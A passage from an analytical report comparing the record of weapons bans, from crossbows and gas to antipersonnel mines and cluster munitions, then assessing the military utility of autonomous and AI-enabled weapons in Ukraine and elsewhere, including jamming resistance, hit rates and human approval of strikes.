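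Three months later Estonia's defence minister recommended leaving the treaty. Neither mines nor their known uses had changed in that time. Russia was by then sending more men forward on foot, which weakened Kalniņš's point about mechanised infantry, but the ministers' statement did not mention this. They seem to have thought that Russia was more likely to attack and that American help was less certain. In that situation even a modestly useful weapon is worth more, and denying it to the army is harder to explain to voters. The ministers may also have wanted to show Russia that they were preparing for a long defence.

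Finland, Lithuania and Poland have since indicated that they will make antipersonnel mines, and Polish officials have discussed laying up to a million along the borders with Russia and Belarus. Their plans to spend money on the mines suggest that these governments value them as more than a gesture. They also have to replace stocks that the treaty made them destroy. Finland had kept only about 12,000 mines for training, so the ban delayed its return to the weapon but did not prevent it.

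### Did utility rise or horror fall?

The withdrawals show that a weapon's perceived utility can rise after a ban. Armies gave up antipersonnel mines when they expected peacekeeping and small wars, and some governments wanted them back when invasion became likely again. A shortage of the usual substitute likewise made cluster munitions seem more useful. A government's judgment that a weapon is useless depends partly on its prediction of which wars it will fight, and that prediction can be wrong.

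There is less evidence that horror at mines declined. The five departing states had condemned Russia's use of mines in Ukraine. In December 2024 they and 168 other states voted for the UN's annual resolution supporting the treaty, and only Russia voted against it. Two months earlier, Finland and its Nordic neighbours had reaffirmed their commitment to the treaty. When Finland decided to leave, its leaders promised to use mines responsibly, which suggests they still thought the weapon had a bad reputation.

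Other members' reactions are less reassuring. The president of the International Committee of the Red Cross said that the consensus that had made mines a symbol of inhumanity was starting to fracture. At least 22 of the treaty's more than 160 members expressed concern, and ICBL-CMC called the response relatively muted. A country that used poison gas would surely have faced a stronger response. Sympathy for states threatened by Russia probably explains much of the silence, but that sympathy can also weaken the stigma. Once mines seem acceptable for a good cause, later users can claim that their cause is good too.

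Cluster munitions attract selective disapproval too. Israel and Cambodia have not joined the convention, but both protested when their enemies allegedly used the weapons, which ICBL-CMC (2025) takes as evidence that the stigma extends beyond member states. Israel's protest followed an Iranian missile attack in June 2025. That September, Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States, according to Handicap International (2026). So Israel thought the accusation would embarrass Iran but was still willing to sell the weapons itself.

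### Are the bans collapsing?

Those who fear a collapse can point to how quickly states have left the mine treaty. None left in its first 26 years, and then five did within about two months of one another. Finland, Lithuania and Poland may soon be producing mines, and rich members that used to press others to join have become less convincing advocates. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress of a planned delivery of almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions, according to Handicap International. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports new production in several other countries and evidence that North Korea has supplied Russia.

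One can also argue that the bans are holding, because almost every member has stayed. The Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon have joined the mine treaty since early 2025, Lebanon despite a hostile border and a recent history of war. No other state has followed Lithuania out of the cluster munitions convention, and Vanuatu has joined it. The states that left the mine treaty gave notice and waited six months instead of violating it while still members, so they evidently cared about meeting their legal obligations, even though they no longer wanted to be bound by the treaty.

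The members with the strongest reason to want mines, however, are those that border Russia and fear an attack. There were seven in Europe when the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began: Norway, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine. Five have left and Ukraine has tried to suspend its obligations, so only Norway remains a full participant. Its border with Russia is short and in the far north, away from most of its people.

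The fighting between Thailand and Cambodia in 2025 tested the ban again, this time between two treaty members. Thailand says Cambodian troops laid fresh mines that injured Thai soldiers on patrol. Cambodia denies this and says the mines are left over from earlier wars. A British-based specialist who examined photographs thought the mines had been in the ground for a few months at most. In its 2026 report, the Monitor found evidence of new use in the border area but did not say who was responsible.

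The mine ban has held well among states at peace but badly among those that face or fear invasion by a neighbour. The cluster convention has no confirmed violation by a member, but it has been tested less severely because Ukraine, Russia, Israel, the United States, Finland, Poland, Estonia and Latvia never joined. Of the five states that have left the mine treaty, only Lithuania had joined the cluster convention, and it left that convention first.

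## What the cases show when compared

The ban on antipersonnel mines, like many older bans, has held in some wars or for some states and failed elsewhere. The table below compares the cases. Its second column shows what armed forces thought of the weapon when governments agreed to the rule or first came under pressure to break it.

| Weapon and rule | Utility as judged then | Kind of horror | Substitute | Form of rule | Outcome | Tested in war? |
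|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbow, 1097 and 1139 | High | Threat to social order | Longbow, after long training | Use ban, Christian victims only | Failed | Yes |
| Firearms in Japan, from 1607 | Low during the peace | Little | Not needed | Control of gunsmiths, no ban | Few guns made for 250 years | No |
| Exploding bullets, 1868 | Low against soldiers, later high against aircraft | Wounds | Ordinary bullets, against soldiers only | Use ban among parties | Held against soldiers only | Yes |
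| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Modest, higher in British colonies | Wounds | Jacketed bullets | Use ban among parties | Mostly held | Yes |
| Gas shells, 1899 | Low in 1899, useful by 1915 | Wounds | High explosive, partly | Use ban among parties | Failed | Yes |
| Gas, 1925 | Useful, not decisive | Wounds, civilians | High explosive, mostly | Use ban, with a right to retaliate | Held between major powers, broken against weaker enemies | Yes |
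| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Low for modern armies, higher for Syria | Wounds, civilians | Precision bombs | Possession ban with inspections | Declared stocks destroyed, Syria broke it, tear gas in Ukraine | Yes |
| Submarines against merchant ships, 1930 and 1936 | High | Civilians | None for Germany | Limits on use | Failed within weeks | Yes |
| Bombing of cities, 1907 to 1939 | High | Civilians | Few | Limits on targets | Failed | Yes |
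| Biological weapons, 1972 | Low in Washington, rising in Moscow | Civilians | Nuclear weapons, for the superpowers | Possession ban without inspections | Soviet Union broke it from the start | Hardly |
| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | Very high to own | Civilians | None | Possession and use ban | All nine owners refuse it | No |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Modest | Wounds | Dazzlers, bullets | Ban on use and transfer | No proven breach | Hardly |
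| Antipersonnel mines, 1997 | Modest, higher beside Russia | Civilians, wounds | Partial | Possession ban | Most members obey, five left | Yes |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Useful | Civilians | Ordinary shells, when available | Possession ban with exemptions | No proven breach, one member left | Hardly |

### Which cases fit the claim

The bans on exploding bullets, expanding bullets and blinding lasers fit the strong form of the claim. These weapons caused horrible wounds, a permitted weapon did nearly the same job, and the bans have mostly held. The crossbow, the submarine, the bomber and nuclear weapons fit it too, because states wanted them enough to break the rule or refuse to accept it. But all seven cases also fit Royse's older view that utility decides almost everything, so they can't show that horror makes any difference.

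Gas after 1925, chemical weapons after 1993, mines and cluster munitions fit only the weak form. None of these weapons was decisive, so the strong form allows a ban to hold but cannot explain why it held for some states and not for others. The weak form can explain this because it treats utility as a matter of degree. Finland, for example, left the mine treaty when an invasion seemed more likely, which made mines more useful to it but no less horrible.

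Biological weapons and the gas shells of 1899 fit neither form well. American officials in 1972 and the delegates of 1899 expected little from these weapons, so the weak form would have given both bans good odds, yet both failed. The strong form is compatible with the failures, but only because it never promises that a ban on a horrible weapon with little use will hold. That makes it hard to refute, but of limited help to a government deciding whether to negotiate. (Japanese firearms test neither form, since Japan never banned them.)

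None of the fourteen cases is a ban that clearly held, under pressure, on a weapon that was both decisive and horrible. The cases therefore support the utility half of the strong form, but they give less support to the horror half. Scharre and Lamberth count the bans on weapons in Antarctica and on the Moon as successes, and governments agreed to these mainly to prevent arms races, though few wanted weapons there anyway. The 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles is a stronger counterexample, because both had already deployed them. Few people thought these missiles more horrible than the nuclear missiles the treaty allowed, yet it lasted until 2019. However, both countries kept similar missiles on ships and aircraft as substitutes, and they never fought a war that would have tested the treaty.

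### A tally of past attempts

Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts at arms control and code each by motive and success. Three are ancient Indian rules whose effect is unknown. The table below covers the other 41.

| Motive | Attempts | Coded as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing unnecessary suffering, alone or with other aims | 13 | 1 |
| Protecting civilians, but not preventing suffering | 10 | 4 |
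| Only preventing arms races or keeping stability | 14 | 0, though 4 later lapsed or collapsed |
| Keeping political control | 4 | 1 |

Rules against cruel wounds seem to have held much better than rules meant to protect civilians. The only failure in the first group is the 1899 ban on gas shells. The second group has four failures: the 1907 rule on undefended towns, the proposals to abolish submarines, the later rules on submarines, and the 1980 protocol on mines.

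These 23 attempts are too few to support much of a conclusion. If five failures were spread among them at random, the first group would have one or none about 9 per cent of the time. Even this calculation makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it treats the attempts as independent. Seven of the thirteen attempts in the first group concern poison, gas or disease, and several of those rules grew out of earlier ones. Submarines and mines each appear twice in the second group.

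The authors also did the coding themselves, in 2022, and some of it is debatable. They count the Hague rule against poison as a success, although armies fought the gas war of 1915 to 1918 while it was in force. They count the Biological Weapons Convention as generally successful, despite the huge Soviet programme. Recoding both as failures would make the comparison three out of thirteen against four out of ten, which would remove most of the difference. They also rated the 1997 mine treaty generally successful while it was still intact. But counting the proposals to abolish submarines as a failed ban is harsh, because they never became a rule that anyone could break.

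### Why cruel weapons are often useless ones

The tally has no separate measure of utility, and the suffering group has low utility almost by definition, because governments can call a weapon's wounds unnecessary only if they think something less cruel would suffice. Watts notes that an 1874 text covered weapons "calculated to cause" such suffering, while the English version of the 1899 rules covers those "of a nature to cause" it. Both wordings require comparing the wound with the military need.

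Scharre and Lamberth give the example of a bullet that leaves glass in the body. The glass does not help stop the soldier, but surgeons cannot find it with X-rays. They also cite a German bayonet of the First World War with a serrated edge for sawing wood, though an ordinary bayonet and a separate saw could do both jobs. The serrated bayonet reportedly caused terrible wounds, and Germany withdrew it after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers caught with one.

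Rules that protect civilians don't involve such a comparison. A bomber can be indispensable to an air force and still kill everyone living near its target. The civilian group therefore probably contains more useful weapons, which could explain why its bans fail more often, even if people were equally horrified by both groups.

Incendiary weapons show how the confusion arises. In 1980, governments limited their use only to protect civilians, because armies wanted to keep using fire against soldiers in bunkers. Scharre and Lamberth code that protocol as one meant to protect civilians. If armies had found fire useless against soldiers, governments might well have counted the same burns as unnecessary suffering.

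Comparing two cruel weapons that do the same job is a better test of horror. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, notes that the Allies came to accept burning Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, while some considered gas illegitimate for the same task. Gas probably would not have been crueller, but it carried a stronger stigma than fire, reinforced by decades of treaties. Scharre and Lamberth observe that ancient Indian codes condemned both poisoned and fire-tipped weapons, so a long history of disapproval isn't enough to create a strong modern ban. They consider the process dependent on earlier rules and "not always logical".

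### Reciprocity, clear rules and the number of states

Fear of retaliation often predicts wartime behaviour better than horror does. Italy, Japan and Iraq used gas against enemies who could not retaliate with gas, and Germany bombed Warsaw while still sparing London. But restraint between Britain and Germany collapsed even though each could bomb the other's cities. Fear of retaliation also cannot explain why members of the mine treaty destroyed their stocks while Russia kept its own. It helps explain when armies obey a rule, but does little to explain which weapons governments choose to ban.

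Complete bans have usually outlasted partial ones, perhaps because rival armies can more easily keep a clear rule. Mines offer the closest thing to a fair comparison between the two. The 1997 treaty banning them did much better than the 1980 protocol, which only regulated them and failed. But the comparison is imperfect, because the Cold War had ended in the meantime and several of the states that valued mines most stayed out of the 1997 treaty.

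A ban's clarity may be partly a result of the weapon's low utility. Governments agree to a complete ban when they can do without the weapon, and otherwise ask for exceptions. Even the mine and cluster munition treaties, which look simple, have exceptions in their definitions. A complete ban can still fail, as the one on biological weapons did in the Soviet Union.

Agreements should also be easier when fewer states need to join. Washington and Moscow made several lasting deals on nuclear arms because they had most of the weapons. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the later collapse of limits on missile defences, intermediate-range missiles and conventional forces in Europe to the emergence of more competing powers. Most of these agreements limited what states could build or deploy in peacetime, when a government has more time to respond to cheating than an army has in battle.

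The number of states that have a weapon explains much less about whether governments will give it up entirely. Having fewer parties makes a deal easier to negotiate and monitor, but does not make them more willing to accept it. Only nine states would have to disarm to abolish nuclear weapons, far fewer than had to destroy their mines, and none of the nine is willing.

### Military culture

Legro compared submarine warfare, bombing and gas to find out why restraint lasted only for gas in the Second World War. At the start, Britain and Germany wanted to limit all three and thought all three militarily important. A 1939 British review forecast greater use of chemical troops than in the previous war. Because the comparison covers the same two countries in the same war, different stakes cannot explain the different results. Legro focused on accidents and isolated violations, asking why some led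 to escalation while governments ignored others.

Legro's explanation is military culture, an armed service's beliefs about the right way to fight. A service that favours a kind of warfare plans and trains for it and is quick to treat an enemy's mistake as a reason to escalate, while one that dislikes it looks for reasons to overlook the mistake.

German submarine crews had trained to attack merchant shipping aggressively. On the day Britain entered the war, one crew sank the liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people, despite strict orders to spare passenger ships. The evening was clear and the submarine was close, so Legro doubts that confusion alone explains the mistake. The British navy saw little value in submarine attacks on trade. A week after the *Athenia* sank, a British submarine accidentally sank another British submarine. In December, a third British submarine found the German liner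 *Bremen* within easy range, but surfaced and ordered it to stop, as the rules required. The *Bremen* was carrying troops and was in fact a lawful target.

The two air forces differed in the opposite direction, as Britain's centred its doctrine on bombing the enemy's homeland while Germany's mostly prepared to support the army. Germany did not retaliate when British bombers hit Mönchengladbach in May 1940, and Hitler reportedly assumed someone had panicked. The accidental German raid on London that August involved twelve aircraft and killed four people, but Churchill responded by sending about 100 bombers towards Berlin.

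Neither the British nor the German army liked gas. British officers had resented the chemists who came with it in the First World War, and gas hindered the fast-moving attacks that the German army preferred. When Polish troops used mustard gas in 1939, German commanders assumed that nobody senior had ordered it. General Franz Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In 1943, in the Italian port of Bari, German bombs hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. The gas spread through the harbour and the town, and the Allies tried to hide what had happened.

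Legro tested culture against three other explanations in seven episodes. The first was that accidents and confusion cause escalation, the second that each side fears the other will strike first, and the third that armed forces escalate wherever they have plans and routines for doing so. Culture correctly predicted all seven outcomes, and the explanation based on plans and routines correctly predicted three. The other two explanations were each correct in two of the six episodes for which Legro scored a clear prediction.

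The comparison is careful, but its perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because Legro both described the cultures and scored the episodes, and there were only two countries. Churchill had asked in July about bombing Berlin, with a planning date of 1 September, so the German mistake may have given him an excuse for something he already wanted to do. The British navy abandoned its restraint towards German merchant ships in the spring of 1940, which suggests that culture delayed escalation at sea without preventing it. The American navy is even harder to explain by culture, since Legro says it had neglected submarines before the war, yet it ordered unlimited attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of Pearl Harbor.

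*Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step* (Legro, 2014) describes wartime decisions on the use of force as "least likely" cases for a cultural explanation. If habits and beliefs influence governments even when survival may be at stake, they probably matter in calmer periods too.

Culture and utility partly overlap as explanations, because an army that considers gas a nuisance also rates its utility low. Legro's study mainly shows that how useful a weapon seems depends on more than its technical performance. Britain's navy, for example, made little effort to prepare submarines for attacks on trade, even though it expected to fight Japan, an island country that depended on shipping.

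### When a weapon helps the enemy more

A useful weapon is also useful to the enemy, so high utility can give a government a reason to support a ban. A government should want a ban when it expects to lose more from its enemy's use of the weapon than it would gain from its own, and when it believes the enemy will obey the ban.

Britain's positions on weapons bans followed its interests more closely than they followed the degree of horror, though people may have been sincerely horrified by each weapon. Britain defended expanding bullets, which mostly its own troops used, but came to support a ban on aerial bombing and proposed abolishing submarines, because aircraft and submarines threatened its power at sea.

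The same reasoning shows why such proposals usually fail. If a weapon helps one country at another's expense, the country it helps has a strong reason to refuse a ban. A ban is more likely to succeed when each side would lose more from the enemy's use of the weapon than it would gain from its own. Britain and Germany were roughly in that position with gas in the Second World War, but Japan and China were not, because only Japan had it.

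A weapon's utility should therefore include the effects of the enemy's response. This makes the claim more accurate but harder to test, since historians have to estimate what each government expected its enemy to do. It also brings utility closer to reciprocity, because part of a weapon's value depends on whether the enemy can use it too. The prospect of mutual loss is still not enough to make a ban possible. Nuclear war would be disastrous for both sides, but neither can be sure its rival would disarm.

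### Weapons nobody tried to ban

These comparisons cover only weapons that somebody tried to restrict, so the machine gun and the high-explosive shell are mostly missing, although they killed far more soldiers in the First World War than gas did. Usefulness probably explains why nobody seriously tried to ban shells, since their fragments cause dreadful wounds and a lack of horror can't be the reason. Including both weapons would strengthen the case that utility prevents bans from being proposed, but it wouldn't show whether a ban holds once states have agreed to it.

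Useless weapons can also disappear from the record. Armies abandon many weapons without a treaty because the weapons are heavy, unreliable or obsolete. Some successful bans may have covered weapons that armies would have dropped anyway. This is especially a problem for bans on low-utility weapons, which make up most of the evidence for the claim.

The comparison also depends on what researchers count as an attempted ban. Scharre and Lamberth's list omits the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, while Crootof counts nuclear weapons among four failed bans, along with crossbows, aerial bombardment and submarines. Crootof labels the bans on cluster munitions, mines, biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers "un/successful", which fairly describes their mixed records. All four failed bans covered very effective weapons, but nine cases are too few to separate effectiveness from other possible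 causes.

Unwritten restraint is the easiest kind to miscount, because an unwritten limit that both sides ignored from the beginning would have left little for a historian to find. Scharre and Lamberth include three examples without any formal agreement: the German bayonet, neutron bombs, and anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War. They code all three as successes, though they consider the restraint on anti-satellite weapons under threat.

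## How useful autonomous and AI-enabled weapons have proved

Autonomous weapons vary in military utility because the term covers very different machines. For decades, warships have carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles without further human action. Many of the "AI drones" in the news from Ukraine are less autonomous than those guns, because a person still picks the target and the software only steers the drone into it. The table sorts the weapons into four groups.

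| Group | Examples | In service since | Who selects the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive systems that fire at incoming missiles | American Phalanx naval gun | About 1980 | The machine, once a crew switches it on |
| Munitions that search for radars or vehicles | Israeli Harpy, some anti-tank weapons | Late 1980s | The machine, within limits that people set |
| Drones that complete an attack after losing their radio link | Ukrainian short-range drones with guidance software | Small numbers by 2024, large numbers from 2025 | A person, before the link fails |
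| AI decision-support systems | American Maven, Israeli Lavender | About 2017 | A person, from targets that software proposes |

Only the first two groups are autonomous weapons in the usual sense. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out that this definition includes missiles that home in on radar signals as well as futuristic robots. The definition also covers the target-seeking German, French and Swedish shells that the cluster munitions convention exempts. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) treats weapons that depend on machine learning as a separate problem, because older autonomous weapons such as the Harpy follow simple signals and behave predictably.

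Some weapons can belong to more than one group. The Hornet, a small American-made drone that Ukraine sends against trucks far behind the front, can find and attack a vehicle with nobody watching, or its operator can choose the target over a video link.

### What autonomy adds

In Ukraine, the main benefit of AI-enabled weapons has been resistance to jamming. The pilot of a first-person-view drone steers by video from its camera and loses control when radio noise drowns out the link. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer on a Ukrainian drone team in late 2024 and early 2025, became disillusioned with drones that were so easy to jam (Axe, 2026, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*). With AI guidance, the pilot marks a target while the picture is still clear, and the software steers the drone the rest of the way.

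Jamming can also block or falsify satellite navigation, which matters more to long-range drones. The Ukrainian defence ministry says AI helps by comparing the drone's camera footage of roads, rivers and the shape of the land with preloaded satellite images to work out where the drone is (Euromaidan Press, 2026).

Speed matters most in defence against missiles. A missile skimming the sea at 300 metres a second might come into a ship's view about 25 kilometres away, which gives the crew a little over 80 seconds to respond. A missile three times as fast would give them less than half a minute, and several may arrive together.

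Autonomy also lets a few people control many vehicles. In a British test in Wales, eight quadcopters took off and found targets by themselves, and a person's only role was to give permission to strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026). Operators need less training too. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that soldiers could learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day.

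Unmanned vehicles keep soldiers out of danger, often without being autonomous. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. People operated the robots by remote control.

### Hit rates, scale and cost

The best-known hit rates come from CSIS, which interviewed Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. It reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent, and that units could often use one or two drones on a target instead of eight or nine. The two findings are consistent, because each success takes about seven drones on average at a 15 per cent success rate and fewer than two at 75 per cent. If these figures are right, AI guidance would save money even if it tripled the price of a drone. But some of those interviewed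 sell the equipment, and an attack could count as successful if the drone came down within a "reasonable radius" of its target.

Successes are hard to confirm. In 2024 a Ukrainian software maker told The Christian Science Monitor that his company had delivered more than 10,000 copies of its targeting program. He was certain of many destroyed supply targets but only three tanks, because jamming around valuable targets often kept anyone from seeing the result.

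Ukraine held a more controlled test in 2026. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that seven companies had to fly a drone 2 kilometres, detect a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it after the pilot let go of the controls. Six passed by hitting the vehicle at least twice in three attempts (LB.ua, 2026). A drone that hits only half the time would pass such a test half the time, so a pass is weak evidence that any one product is reliable. But if all seven drones had been that unreliable, the chance of six or more passing would have been only about 6 per cent. However, a vehicle on a test range is easier to find than a truck among civilian traffic.

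The ministry also says that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of the year, though the starting number may have been very small. Figures for particular drones are more useful. According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones of all kinds. An unnamed defence source told the defence publisher Janes that by September 2026 Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months against targets inside Russia, and that most of these strikes used AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*).

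These figures do not measure attacks made without human approval. Euromaidan Press' *So many Ukrainian AI drones are hunting Russian trucks* (2026) describes Hornets as finding and striking targets by themselves. But in TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer in the Azov corps, which developed the campaign against Russian supply roads, said that the drones could complete an attack alone but that the unit's policy was that an operator must decide. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, says that until that summer both sides had used machine vision at scale only after an operator had chosen the target.

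One of the few known exceptions comes from a Ukrainian drone maker, who said that in 2024 his side sent ten quadcopters to the front with orders to attack whatever they found. Piloted drones later surveyed the area and found that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware. If the account is true, the attack was historic, but its results were modest for ten drones.

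### Separating autonomy from cheap drones

Drones had transformed the war before most of them had AI guidance. Schmidt (2025), a former head of Google, and a co-author wrote in August 2025 that drones accounted for 90 per cent of destroyed Russian tanks and armoured vehicles and 80 per cent of Russian casualties. Schmidt invests in companies that supply drones to Ukraine and founded the one that makes the Hornet, so he is not a neutral source. The figures cover all drones, and Axe dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for those that fly further, so human pilots must have guided most of the attacks.

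The campaign against Russian supply roads is the best evidence that AI has had a large effect. BBC News' *Ukraine using AI drones to strike vital convoys supplying Russian troops* (2026) confirmed footage of at least 14 attacks published in one week in May and reported that Ukraine was starting to regain more ground than it lost for the first time since 2023. The Kyiv Independent describes filling stations running out of petrol in occupied Sevastopol and long queues in other occupied cities. Axe thinks AI-guided drones with this range may prove decisive.

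Others doubt that the attacks have done so much. The newsletter Events in Ukraine cites an analyst sympathetic to Ukraine who estimated that drones hit at most 1 to 5 per cent of the vehicles on key roads. According to the Ukrainian publication Strana, either side would need tens or hundreds of times more strikes to make a big difference at the front. But the percentage may understate the effect. If a truck has a 3 per cent chance of being hit on each journey, it has about a 60 per cent chance of being hit at least once in 30 journeys. Drivers and commanders would probably change their behaviour well before then.

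Even if the campaign proves decisive, autonomy would be only part of the reason. Azov's officer credited new engines and satellite links with extending the drones' range from about 50 kilometres to as much as 250. At that distance the loads are larger and Russia has far more road to protect. Piloted drones also take part, although jamming can interrupt their control signals. Isolating the effect of autonomy would require comparing losses and hits for both kinds of drone on the same roads, and no army has published such a comparison.

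Ukrainian units also avoid jamming by controlling some drones through a trailing fibre-optic cable instead of by radio, which lets the pilot watch until impact. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20 per cent. This is strong evidence that autonomy has a good substitute at short range. But a cable can snag or break, and a drone can't trail one for 200 kilometres.

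### Errors, countermeasures and loss of control

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It was one of about six drones that sent no radio signals. Investigators found that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and each carried a small Nvidia computer costing a few hundred dollars. They believe that an operator directs such a drone towards a place such as a petrol station, and that its software then picks the exact target, for example propane tanks.

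According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get round a building and missed its target. It had no antenna, so nobody could have called it off. The account relies on Ukrainian officials and experts, who showed reporters two similar drones but not the wreckage of the one that killed people. The incident is also weak evidence that machines confuse civilians with soldiers, since the operators seem to have deliberately sent the drone to a petrol station in a city.

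Older weapons provide better examples of misidentification. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries mistook a British and an American aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* accepts that some autonomous anti-tank weapons might attack civilian construction vehicles. It argues that this risk should make commanders careful about where they use such weapons, but does not make the weapons themselves unlawful.

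Machine learning can also fail in ways that are harder to predict. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a model's accuracy can fall sharply in conditions that differ from its training data, even when a person would think the difference irrelevant. Software that learned to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert. Performance on Ukrainian roads is therefore weak evidence of how well the same drones would work in Taiwan or the Sahel.

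The enemy can also create unfamiliar conditions deliberately. Russian soldiers have painted trucks with white stripes and swirls, apparently to confuse the drones' software. They have also hung nets over roads and posted men with shotguns every 50 metres along critical routes. Azov's officer said that none of this was working yet, but that equipment could become obsolete within three months. He or she estimated that jamming made up only about 10 per cent of efforts to stop drones, so a drone that is immune to jamming still has to survive the other defences.

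### What armed forces are paying for

As with earlier weapons, military spending and organisation show how much commanders value these systems. The Pentagon requested about $13.4 billion for autonomous and unmanned systems in its 2026 budget request. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Each service will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

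*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 under a four-star officer. Congress would have to authorise it. The memo gives the command's purpose as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones. Hegseth named the project after Agincourt, where English longbowmen defeated a larger French army in 1415.

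The new command is good evidence that the Pentagon wants large numbers of unmanned vehicles, but weaker evidence that it needs them to attack without human approval. Most of what the memo describes would also work with a person choosing each target.

Ukraine has a more urgent reason to invest. According to CSIS, its central aim is to replace soldiers with machines in direct combat, because Russia has far more people. The officials and manufacturers CSIS interviewed expected people to keep making the decision to attack, at least for now. But Ukraine has also run tests in occupied Crimea of drones that select their own targets, so it has not ruled out leaving that decision to machines.

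### What would an army lose if a person approved every target?

Drones that finish an attack after losing their link are clearly useful, and an army could keep nearly all of that usefulness under a rule against machines choosing their own targets. A person has already chosen the target, and the software only completes the attack. CSIS found that people were still deciding whom to attack, so its success rates of 70 to 80 per cent are evidence for drones with human approval.

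Drones that hunt for vehicles would lose more. CSIS says target-recognition software works from about a kilometre away in combat, so the operator would need a working link until the drone was roughly that close. Hornets can maintain that link through Starlink, the satellite internet service. UNN quotes the Institute for the Study of War as saying Russian forces can jam or shoot down Hornets only when the drones are not using Starlink or have not had time to lock on to a target.

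The number of decisions also seems manageable. More than 10,000 Hornets in three months is about 110 a day along the whole front. At ten minutes per decision, the work would take about 18 hours a day, which a few people could share. They would have to be available when a drone found a target, and a raid in which hundreds of drones found targets at once would be harder to supervise. But the British test suggests that one person can approve strikes for a group of drones without piloting each one.

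Requiring human approval limits an army most when jamming cuts the link before the drone can see its target. A person can still approve a fixed target before launch, and the drone can find its way by comparing the ground with stored images. But nobody knows in advance where a moving truck will be, so the army would have to let it go or use another weapon. Russia has no satellite network comparable to Starlink, which may help explain why it has tried drones without antennas. The United States could face the same problem in a war with China, which could attack its satellites. The extra advantage of letting these drones choose their own targets is still unproven, but it could become large for an army that cannot keep its links open.

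Autonomy is useful but not decisive for munitions that hunt radars. The maker of the autonomous Harpy also sells a supervised version, the Harop, which sends video to an operator who can confirm or abort the attack. Azerbaijan used Harops effectively against Armenian forces in 2020. A fully autonomous version still has an advantage where heavy jamming protects air defences, but radars give off distinctive signals and a commander usually knows roughly where they are.

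Defences against drones are easier to supervise than defences against fast missiles. The Shahed, a propeller-driven attack drone that Russia launches in large numbers, flies only about three kilometres a minute. *Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes an interceptor system that automates 95 per cent of the process but leaves an operator to select the Shahed and order the attack. UNN's *Next-generation interceptors* gives the Ukrainian commander's figure of more than 3,500 Russian drones destroyed by interceptors in May 2026, but not how many of the interceptors had this automation.

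When several supersonic missiles approach a ship, its crew can switch an autonomous defence system on, watch it and switch it off, but they don't have time to approve every shot. If they had to, some missiles would get through. No alternative with closer human supervision works as well. Autonomy can therefore determine whether the ship survives, though that may not decide the war. Navies would be very unlikely to give up these systems, which usually target missiles rather than people.

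A ban on autonomous weapons would not formally restrict decision-support systems, because a person already orders each attack. They are valuable because they save labour. Officers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps reported that about 20 people using Maven could do work that took a targeting staff of more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. Army Recognition (2026) describes commanders in Ukraine using planning software from the American company Palantir to route drone strikes. These systems clearly help the staffs that use them, but finding targets faster helps an army win only if they are the right targets.

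In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 that Lavender, an AI system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike. Israel's army denied that it used a system to identify militants and said that analysts made independent checks. If the officers were right, approval was quick mainly because people barely checked Lavender's results, and a rule requiring proper checks would take away some of the speed the army had gained.

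## How horrible people find autonomous weapons

Military budgets and weapons orders show how useful armies expect autonomous weapons to be. There is no comparable record of how horrible these weapons seem, but researchers can ask people directly. Polls measure how many people object to a weapon, and survey experiments, which randomly vary the details of a question, show what makes people object more or less.

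### Ranking weapons by experiment

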